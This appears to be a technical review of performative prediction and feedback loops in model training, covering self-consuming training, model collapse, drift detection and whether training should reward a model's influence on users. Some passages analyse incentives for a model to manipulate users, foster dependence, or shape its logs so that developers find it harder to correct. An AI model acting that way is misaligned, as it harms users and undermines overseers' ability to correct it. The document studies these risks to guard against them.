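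### When training on a model's own outputs amplifies a bias

These experiments measure how users respond to a model. The log also changes because it includes the model's own outputs, and several studies have tracked this feedback loop over many rounds. Nearly all of them use cross-entropy or another form of maximum likelihood, so their results apply to supervised updates and may not carry over to policy gradients.

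Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, start with examples labelled by people. In each round, people label m new examples, the current model labels k more, and the next model trains on all the examples so far. Suppose the data contain photographs of healthcare workers who could be doctors or nurses, and 67% of the labels are "nurse". A model that always picks the likeliest label will label every new photograph "nurse", raising the share of nurses in the data, while a model that samples its labels will choose "nurse" 67% of the time and leave the share unchanged.

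Taori and Hashimoto call a training method uniformly faithful if a model's outputs match its training data on some measure of bias, to within an error δ. They prove that the total bias then never exceeds

(m + k)/m × δ.

The limit is 2δ if the model labels half of the new examples and 5δ if it labels 80% of them, but there is no limit if humans label none of them.

We can apply this to a two-style service that samples slightly conservatively, so B answers appear 90% as often as the model's probabilities imply. At p = 0.2, the service gives 18% B answers, so δ is two points. If the developer trains on all of the service's logged outputs and nothing else, p falls by a tenth each round until B disappears. If half of each new log comes from people who write in style B 20% of the time, the service levels off at 16.4% B answers, which is 3.6 points below the human rate and within the four-point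 limit. If only a fifth comes from people, it levels off at 12.9%, a gap of 7.1 points against a limit of ten.

The experiments follow a similar pattern. In an image-classification task where half the pictures were dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.3 percentage points over about 90 rounds when the model labelled half the new data, and by 0.8 points when it labelled 80%. The classifiers also became more accurate because they had more data. In the second task, describing the people and actions in photographs, the initial model was far from faithful. In categories with more women than men, 70% of the people were labelled female, but the model predicted "female" 90% of the time, and at least 95% of the time after 16 rounds.

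For language models, the choice of decoding method mattered most. Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2 small to complete sentences. With nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the most likely ones, the average number of quotation marks per output (a sign of repetitive text) rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, which looks for a highly probable completion, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7. Deliberately overfitting the beam-search model lowered the final number to 0.8, but the text became less coherent and the model repeated more of its training data.

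The theory and experiments assume that the inputs always come from the same distribution. This assumption is reasonable for photographs that people would have taken anyway, but it excludes the main effect in the running example, where the model's answers change the user's next request. A developer can use the result to predict how a style spreads through the logged outputs, but not how users' requests will change.

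### Retraining on outputs that users picked

People rarely keep everything a model produces. Midjourney, an image generator, shows four pictures for each prompt, and users choose which one to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied models that train only on such choices. In their theory, a user sees K outputs and picks each with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. The next model learns the picked outputs by maximum likelihood. If K is very large, the new probability of an output x is

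p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) e^{r(x)} / E_{p_t}[e^r].

Each round multiplies each output's probability by e^r, where r is the output's reward, and then rescales the probabilities. After t rounds, the model is the same as one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty of strength 1/t, although no update takes a reward as input. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in proportion to its variance, until only the highest-reward outputs remain.

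Filtered fine-tuning on the two-style log has the same form, with approval rates in place of e^r. But the settled approval rate falls instead of rising, from 67% to 66.8% after one round and 66.5% after two, because requests get harder as B answers disappear. The theorem assumes that an output's reward stays the same however often the model produces it, which isn't true here.

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory with a model that generates small pictures in ten classes. When simulated users preferred aeroplanes, the model produced almost nothing else within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was a classifier's confidence in its own label, regardless of class. The classes still became unequal because the classifier was more confident about some than others. Mixing two parts real pictures with one part picked outputs kept the classes roughly equal while still raising the reward.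 They also proved that real data limit how far the model can move, but the proof requires picked outputs to make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates shown, so less than a quarter for a service that shows four.

People's tastes may also follow what they see. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulated users whose preferences drift towards the model's average output in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. If the model trains only on outputs that users picked, a small initial advantage for one type of output can become permanent. When users initially preferred aeroplanes, more than 95% of the model's pictures were of aeroplanes after 20 rounds. The model moved towards cats when users initially preferred those. When 90% of each training set was real data, the classes stayed almost equally common from either starting point.

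Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough real data, training reaches the same outcome from any starting point. The guarantee is very conservative. For preferences as strong as those in their picture experiments, it requires picked outputs to make up less than one part in ten billion of the training data, but the experiments were stable at 10%. The choice of real data also mattered. When half the training data was real and spread evenly across classes, four classes that users didn't favour each fell from about 10% of outputs to between 6% and 8%. Real data chosen to protect those classes kept all four above 8%, even though it made up only a third of the training data.

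Other work relaxes different assumptions. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) examines users who disagree and finds conditions under which training needs a fixed reference distribution to stay stable. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) examines malicious people choosing outputs and finds that a limited amount of real data doesn't stop them from misdirecting the model. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train on each other's outputs. Increasing the share of human-picked outputs for one model can make that model worse for its own users, because the change affects the other model's outputs, which the first model then trains on.

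Models trained with policy gradients can lose variety in their outputs for a different reason. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected return causes this loss, even when several outputs are equally valid. Developers commonly counter it with a KL penalty or by stopping training early.

### Model collapse when real data remain

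Model collapse is the decline of generative models that train on the outputs of earlier ones. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers in *Position* and found eight definitions of it, some of which conflict. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had increased, but others disagreed because it had stopped growing.

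Much of the disagreement depends on whether earlier data is kept. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) finds that in linear models, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's outputs replace all earlier data. If the outputs are added to the earlier data, the error stays below a fixed limit.

The same difference appears if the two-style developer trains to convergence on all 1,000 outputs in each log. Each round then moves p slightly up or down by chance. If each new log replaces the last, these changes accumulate until one style disappears. The style that disappears will be B four times out of five, even though no user's reaction has affected training. The product p(1 − p), which measures how mixed the answers are, takes about 700 rounds to halve on average. If the developer keeps every log, each new one has less influence than the one before, and the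 standard deviation of p never exceeds about 1.6 points.

Model collapse is not inevitable for a developer who keeps the original real data, although *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes it as inevitable when models train only on generated data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses a simple model that repeatedly estimates the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution from all the data so far. Even if every new example is generated, the expected squared error of the estimated mean never exceeds twice its initial value.

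Turgeman and Tirer also study what happens when each batch mixes real and generated examples and the trainer can't tell them apart. The estimates converge to the truth if and only if

Σ_t (1 − α_t) n_t / N_{t+1} = ∞,

where α_t is the generated share of batch t, n_t is the size of the batch and N_{t+1} is the total amount of data once the batch has joined it. Each term is the fraction of the total that is new and real. Any constant share of real data satisfies this condition, however small, and so does a share that shrinks slowly enough.

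Convergence can still be too slow to be useful. If less than half of each batch is generated, the squared error shrinks about as fast as with only real data, so halving the error takes twice as many rounds. If 90% is generated, halving it takes about 32 times as many rounds. A developer who expects to run a few dozen rounds therefore has good reason to identify generated text and limit its share.

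These guarantees also depend on the kind of model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves a similar result for maximum likelihood under standard assumptions, but it also constructs cases outside those assumptions where the model collapses arbitrarily fast even though the data accumulate. An average error can also hide the loss of rare outputs, which Schaeffer and colleagues consider a real threat. For example, the vocabulary of Kojima and colleagues' deployed instruction-writing model shrank even though they kept all their earlier data.

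Users' messages and corrections in a deployment log may not count as real data, because the theory requires real examples to come from a distribution that the model doesn't affect. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that AI writing assistants change the tone, vocabulary and even the meaning of what people write. A developer who wants an independent reference should therefore save text from before deployment or collect it from people who don't use the model.

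### Detecting model-caused drift in a data stream

Companies often monitor incoming data with drift detectors, programs that raise an alarm when the data change. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) explain in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* why these detectors aren't enough to find changes that a model has caused. ADWIN, a widely used detector, can detect a change in the inputs but doesn't show whether the model caused it. DDM, another common detector, raises an alarm when the model's error rate rises. It missed the model's influence in every test, since feedback can make data easier to predict.

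CheckerBoard tests whether a model's predictions change its future inputs by intervening on those predictions. It divides the inputs into bands and predicts the same label for every input in a band, regardless of the correct answer. After a fixed number of inputs, called the trial length, it swaps the labels. Approving a certain type of loan, for example, might attract similar applicants. If predictions have this effect, each band should grow while it has the label that attracts more inputs and stop growing after the swap. Changes with other causes are unlikely to follow the same schedule.

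In simulations, CheckerBoard reliably detected moderate and strong feedback if the trials were long enough. It mostly did not flag sudden outside changes, unless they came more often than the labels swapped. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20%, even though the statistical test used a threshold of 1%. It failed on credit-card data in which only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent. Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real data with known feedback, so they added artificial feedback to real datasets.

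The method's main drawback is that it deliberately gives some people wrong predictions, which would be unacceptable for loans or medical advice. A chat service can vary something harmless instead. The two-style developer could set p to 0.1 and 0.3 in alternate weeks and see whether the share of easy requests moves between 54% and 62%. With about 300 settled records from each setting, that difference would be twice its standard error.

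Such an experiment is most useful when nothing seems to be changing. Gower-Winter and colleagues found that feedback becomes hard to detect once a model has brought its data to a stable state, because the distribution then stops moving. If training has already removed B answers, half of all requests are easy every week, and a passive detector detects no change. To learn that B answers make later requests easier, the developer would have to give some users B answers again.

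## Adding the effect on later data to the objective, or keeping it out

Suppose the two-style developer runs a test that keeps each user on one style and finds that B answers make users' next requests easier. The developer could include that effect in the training objective, which could raise settled approval from 67% towards 75%, or deliberately leave it out, so that the model gets no credit for changing what people ask. Both options take some work, because the usual updates on a log leave the effect out of the gradient, but choosing between versions by their long-run results brings it back.

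### Counting rewards from later rounds

The most direct way to add the effect is to credit each answer with the user's later approvals as well as its own. The result depends on where the developer stops counting. Suppose the developer divides each user's records into episodes of T rounds and trains the model to maximise total approvals in an episode. A B answer costs 0.1 approvals in its own round and gains 0.2 in the next, but the gain from the last answer falls outside the episode. The derivative of the total with respect to p, the share of B answers, is therefore

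−0.1T + 0.2(T − 1) = 0.1T − 0.2.

This is negative for one round, zero for two, and positive for three or more. For example, if the developer lowers p from 0.2 to 0.1, approval is 68% in the first round and 66% after that, while the old model would have stayed at 67%. Over two rounds, both models average 1.34 approvals per user. Over three, the new model averages 2.00 and the old model 2.01.

A sliding window avoids the loss at the boundary. The developer credits each answer with its own reward and the user's next one, even if that comes in another session, and these two rewards are enough to favour B. Slower effects need longer windows, but each additional reward adds noise. B's true lead is 0.10 whether the developer counts two rewards or ten, but with 1,000 independent users, the measured lead would have the wrong sign about 2% of the time with two rewards and about 20% of the time with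 ten.

Users who leave also complicate the calculation. If the developer adds up approvals, a user who leaves adds nothing more to the total, so training rewards the model for keeping people on the service by any means, including making them dependent. If the developer averages approvals over the remaining records, training can reward the model for driving away users who are hard to please.

### Estimating how the data respond

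Later rewards still miss effects that don't pass through the same user's linked records. Performative gradient descent (PerfGD), the algorithm that Izzo and colleagues propose, instead estimates the data-response term by comparing deployments:

1. Deploy the model, collect data and estimate a quantity that describes their distribution, such as the share of easy requests.
2. For the first few rounds, update the model with the ordinary gradient, which produces several versions to compare.
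3. After that, use the recent versions to estimate how much the distribution changes per unit of change in the parameters.
4. Calculate the data-response term from this slope, add it to the ordinary gradient, update the model and deploy it again.

When the two-style model's p falls from 0.20 to 0.19, the settled share of easy requests falls from 58% to 57.6%. The slope is 0.004/0.01 = 0.4, which is the only number in the data-response term that can't be obtained from the four-field log.

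Real logs would make this slope very noisy. To estimate it with a standard error of 0.1, the developer would need about 490,000 records from each version if their values of p differed by 0.01, but only about 4,900 if they differed by 0.1. Larger differences in p introduce another error, because the response may not be linear. Izzo and colleagues prove an error bound with the same trade-off, in which one term shrinks and another grows as the steps get larger.

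Their example of small-step retraining that settles at twice the optimal value is easiest to understand as a pricing problem. Suppose average demand at price θ is 10 − 2θ. Revenue is θ(10 − 2θ), which peaks at 12.5 when the price is 2.5. A seller who treats current demand as fixed will expect a higher price to bring in more money as long as anyone is buying, so the price rises to 5, where demand and revenue are both zero.

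Izzo and colleagues tested PerfGD on simulated data. In a simulation of pricing five goods whose demand fell as prices rose, PerfGD found the optimal prices, while small-step retraining settled on prices that brought in less revenue and full retraining kept every price at the maximum allowed. In a simulation of spammers who adapted their emails to a filter, PerfGD's final loss was about 9% lower than that of small-step retraining. In a regression problem whose stable point was far from the optimum, its final loss was less than a tenth of that of small-step retraining. These tests favoured PerfGD because it needs to know the form of the data distribution, and the simulations used normal distributions, as it assumed.

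PerfGD also assumes that people respond fully before the next update. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) drops this assumption by estimating how much of the previous distribution persists. Suppose the two-style model's mix of requests moves only a quarter of the way to its settled level in each round. A developer who looked at one round would measure a slope of 0.1 instead of 0.4 and conclude that B lowers approval. This method also estimates that 75% of the old mix persists, and calculates the long-run slope as 0.1/(1 − 0.75) = 0.4.

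A bigger obstacle for language models is that PerfGD needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters. At Composer's rate of one deployment every five hours, a model with 7 billion parameters would need about four million years of deployments. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* suggests estimating how people respond to something much simpler than the parameters, such as a credit score, because that is usually what they react to. If users of the two-style model react only to p, the developer only has to estimate one slope, whatever the size of the network, and ordinary backpropagation gives the effect of each parameter on p. But the developer has to know what users react to. If B answers also became longer between two versions, the method could attribute the effect of length to style.

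Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, propose an estimator that requires knowing only the form of the change that the model causes, for example that it shifts every data point by some amount, rather than the whole data distribution. It is also much less noisy than the score-function estimator, whose variance is about 2,650 times as large in the simplest case of their Gaussian example with 100 dimensions, or 51 times as large with the best baseline. But the new estimator differentiates the loss with respect to the data. Users' requests are text, so the developer would first have to convert them into numerical representations.

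### Measuring the response with trial deployments

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, lists the unknown distribution map (how the data depend on the deployed model) among the field's main challenges. Two methods from 2026 measure this dependence by deploying slightly altered versions of the model instead of relying on past updates.

*Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that deploys the model with each parameter moved slightly up and then slightly down, so a model with n parameters needs 2n extra deployments per step. In one of the paper's simulations, the ordinary gradient was zero at the start, so PerfGD never changed the model and had no different versions to compare. The new method found an improvement. A two-style developer who started PerfGD with cross-entropy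 on all records would have the same problem as in the simulation, because p would stay at 0.2. A variant of the new method needs fewer deployments because it reuses old measurements and refreshes them for one parameter at a time. Both variants still assume a known family of distributions, and Hamaguchi and colleagues expect that the approach may be inefficient for models with far more parameters than the response depends on.

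*Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (Du, Xie and Dong, 2026) presents PTRO, a method that does not need a known family. PTRO deploys one altered version of the model per parameter, predicts how much a candidate update will help, and then deploys the candidate to check. If the actual improvement falls too far short of the prediction, PTRO rejects the candidate and tries a smaller step.

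The two-style developer could use the same check to see that lowering p to 0.1 doesn't help, but would have to wait until requests had settled, because approval rises in the first round.

Du and colleagues tested PTRO on real credit and income data with simulated reactions. When everyone reacted according to the same linear rule, PerfGD made more progress than PTRO with the same number of samples. When two groups reacted in opposite directions, PTRO did best, and one method that relied on a model of the response ended up further from a solution than it had started. A chat service could well have such groups, for example if beginners welcome long explanations and experts leave because of them. But PTRO needs a deployment for every parameter, and Du and colleagues point out that trial versions can affect the people who use them even if the algorithm rejects the update.

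### Differentiating through the next training step

A logged output also changes the next model, an effect that the methods above leave out. Let θ be the current parameters, θ′ the parameters after training on the log, and J(θ′) the next model's performance. If people respond only to individual outputs, the derivative of the next model's expected performance is

∇E[J(θ′)] = E[J(θ′) Σ_i ∇log π(y_i|x_i)] + E[(∂θ′/∂θ)ᵀ ∇J(θ′)].

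The first average contains a sum over the records in the log and measures how the current model affects which outputs enter the log. The second measures how the result of training on a given log depends on the starting parameters.

If the two-style developer trains to convergence on approved outputs, the starting parameters make no difference, so the current model affects the next one only through the log. Raising p by one percentage point raises the next model's share of B answers by about 0.91 points. Each additional point of B answers adds 0.1 points to settled approval, so the derivative over both models is 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19. Counting the effect on the next model nearly doubles the reward for B.

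Opponent-shaping methods apply this idea in games: an agent differentiates through its opponent's next learning step, so it can learn moves that lead the opponent to learn to cooperate. Meta-gradient methods differentiate through an agent's own learning, for example to tune its discount factor. Both are practical in simulations, where researchers can repeat a learning step thousands of times. A company usually gets one log and one new model per round, so it would have only one value of J(θ′) from which to estimate the effects of millions of records. It could simulate the users instead, but the gradient would then be only as reliable as the simulation.

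Another reason to avoid this method is safety, because it rewards outputs for changing the next model in any way that improves the score, including by preserving the current model's habits. This can reward a model for producing records that make it harder for developers to correct. In the example, the 0.91 measures how much of a change in style survives the next round of training.

### Ways to keep the effect out

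The simplest way to keep later effects out of the gradient is to set the discount factor to zero and score each answer only by its own reward. Krueger and colleagues' experiments with population-based training show that this isn't enough if the developer also selects between versions of the model.

The developer can also draw training requests from a fixed pool. The developer saves 1,000 requests, has each new version answer them, and scores the answers with raters or a reward model. The data-response term is zero by design, because the model can't change the pool. But the developer also can't learn from the pool what happens in service. If 58% of the saved requests are easy, training removes B and measured approval rises to 69%, while real users' approval settles at 65%. Refreshing the pool from recent logs would make it more realistic but would let the model influence it again between rounds.

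A stop-gradient is an instruction in the training code to use a value but treat it as a constant when differentiating. Training on a log doesn't need one for the logged requests, because they are fixed before training starts. If a developer instead trained on simulated users and differentiated through the simulation, a stop-gradient on the users' requests would exclude the model's influence on those requests from the gradient.

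Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping to keep selection between versions from rewarding influence. They train several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and rotate the learners through the copies. With enough copies, the outer loop compares the learners' results before any learner returns to a copy it has influenced. In both unit tests, this brought undesirable behaviour close to the level without an outer loop, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time in one setting with ten learners and one-step intervals. Context swapping didn't work well in the simulated news recommender, possibly because the networks all changed their users in similar ways, so each network encountered similar users after each swap.

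Swapping users between candidates can penalise a candidate for improving later requests, as well as remove the reward for doing so. In the earlier A/B test, with p = 0.17 and p = 0.21, the second candidate leads by 0.4 points when each user stays with one candidate. If the developer swaps the two groups after every request, each candidate gets the users its rival has just served, and approval is 67.5% for the first candidate and 66.3% for the second. The first candidate would lead by 0.4 points if the effect on later requests were simply ignored, but swapping widens its lead to 1.2 points because the second candidate's benefit to users now raises its rival's approval. With many candidates, that benefit would have little effect on the average rival, so the penalty would mostly disappear.

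### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Whether an update on fixed data includes an output's effects also depends on what the developer differentiates. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) studies a forecaster whose forecasts can change the events they describe. A strictly proper scoring rule gives an honest forecast the best expected score if the forecast doesn't influence the event. One such rule is the log score, which is the negative of the cross-entropy loss.

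Let q be the forecast probability of an event, f(q) the event's actual probability once people have seen the forecast, and S(q, y) the score for outcome y. Two similar expressions lead to different forecasts:

- With outcomes held fixed, the gradient is E_{y∼f(q)}[∇S(q, y)].
- With outcomes allowed to respond, it is ∇E_{y∼f(q)}[S(q, y)].

Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* shows that, under suitable conditions, training with outcomes held fixed leads to a self-consistent forecast, where f(q) = q. In Perdomo and colleagues' coin example, this is the stable forecast of 75%. If outcomes can respond to the forecast, training on the squared-error score continues to the optimal forecast of about 83%.

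If a model writes its forecast as text and the developer uses the score as the reward, a policy gradient also leads to 83%. Forecasts of 83% have a smaller average squared error than forecasts of 75%, so training makes forecasts of 83% more common. The logged outcomes are fixed, but the average score of each forecast already includes its effect on the coin.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a forecast strictly between 0% and 100% that maximises the expected score is almost never self-consistent. In 948 simulations with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. With two outcomes, a special scoring rule can make this error as small as desired, but it rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee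 an arbitrarily small error, so changing the score is unlikely to solve the problem for a language model that chooses among thousands of tokens.

The difference can be much larger than in the coin example. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. With the paper's formula for the readers' response, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent. If the newspaper repeatedly retrains the AI with outcomes held fixed, any starting forecast between 10% and 60% falls towards 10%, and any between 60% and 90% rises towards 90%. But the forecast with the smallest average squared error is 100%, and publishing it makes the probability of a run about 95%. Its error is smallest because a near-certain run is easier to predict, not because the objective rewards the bank's failure.

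Holding outcomes fixed removes this incentive but doesn't make the outcome safe, because the forecast can still end at 10% or 90% depending on where it starts. Treutlein and Hudson add that a search over learning algorithms could get around a stop-gradient, and that a trained model may pursue a different objective in new situations.

### What happens before the reward

A policy gradient on the forecaster's score includes the forecast's effect on the coin, because the coin lands before the developer scores the forecast and the effect falls within the scored record. In the two-style log, the user's next request arrives after the reward and belongs to another record, so a policy gradient misses B's effect on that request.

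The table shows where each update leads in the two examples, with squared error as the forecaster's reward and a discount above 0.5 for the returns.

| Update | Forecast of heads | Share of B answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on all records | 75% | 20% |
| Policy gradient with single rewards | 83% | 0% |
| Policy gradient with returns | 83% | 100% |

A developer can therefore include an effect in the objective without changing the update, by waiting longer before assigning the reward. Suppose the two-style developer waited for the user's next request and added 0.5 to the reward if that request was easy. B would lose 0.1 in approval and gain 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from the bonus, so a policy gradient with single rewards would favour B. Likewise, rewarding the model when a user renews a subscription rewards everything it did to influence that decision, including things the developer wouldn't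 approve of.

Predicting the outcome separately for each possible decision can sometimes remove a forecast's influence on what it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) considers a forecast of Covid-19 cases that leads policy makers to impose social distancing if it is high. In a simple version, a high forecast prevents the cases and a low one allows them, so no single forecast is correct. Separate forecasts for cases with and without distancing can both be correct, because the forecast affects cases only through that decision. The two-style developer could similarly train a model to predict the next request after each style. Its forecasts of 50% easy requests after A and 90% after B would stay correct if p changed, but an overall forecast of 58% would not.

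### Should training reward influence?

The strongest reason to include the effect is that ignoring it can make a service worse. In the two-style example, ignoring it lowers settled approval by ten points. Influence is also often the purpose of a system. A tutor's explanations, for example, should change what a student asks next. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm that makes its own predictions false because drivers brake in time. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that only answer questions, since people consult them to be influenced by the answers.

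One reason to leave the effect out is that approval can't show why requests became easier. If training rewards easier requests, it reinforces whichever method produces them, and manipulating people may be easier than helping them. Krueger and colleagues consider it intractable to assign the right reward to every possible strategy and side effect, so they try to control which incentives reach the learner.

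In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a predictor whose training never rewards, ranks or selects it for the consequences of deploying its predictions. They argue that causing serious harm would usually take many coordinated errors, which training is unlikely to produce by accident if nothing rewards them. Their theorem shows that the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. The safety argument depends on both quantities being small, which they support with theory instead of experiments.

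This rule would exclude most training on user reactions, including filtered fine-tuning. But Bengio and colleagues allow observed consequences to enter the dataset for a later training run, as facts for the predictor to explain. A predictor could therefore learn that B answers lead to easier requests without being rewarded for causing them. If several forecasts are self-consistent, separate code chooses between them using explicit rules that people can audit. For the bank, that code could choose 10% over 90%. Neither training method in the example would produce that preference.

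*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* tries to stop the oracle from choosing which self-consistent future to announce, rather than remove the influence of its answer. The oracle gives a set of answers instead of a single estimate, though people can still react to the set. The paper proves that a suitable set always exists. When the answer has no influence on the outcome, the set reduces to the usual single estimate.

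One objection to keeping the effect on later data out of the objective is that a system can change people without being rewarded for it. Krueger and colleagues note in a footnote that removing the incentive for a behaviour doesn't prohibit it, and that it may still occur incidentally. Policy-gradient training makes the two-style users' requests harder in this way. A developer could penalise any change in the mix, but this would create an incentive to keep people as they are. Krueger and colleagues don't want to prevent people from being persuaded by good arguments or evidence.

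Unrewarded drift can do as much damage as deliberate steering, but training doesn't search for more effective ways to cause it. A developer can also often detect drift with a comparison group and correct it, whereas training a model to maximise long-run approval may produce forms of influence that improve every number the developer watches. If a service's only long-run measure is approval, it therefore seems safer to keep later effects out of the reward and monitor them separately.

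The two-style developer can keep the ten points. The developer can assign each user to one style for many rounds, then check whether those who got B answers solved their hard problems or stopped asking about them. If B helped, the developer can set p to 1 directly, so the model never gets a reward for steering users. This is practical for a few visible traits, such as style or length, but not for the thousands of smaller choices in every answer. For those, the developer could count later rewards only within a task whose result someone can check, such as getting the user's program to run.
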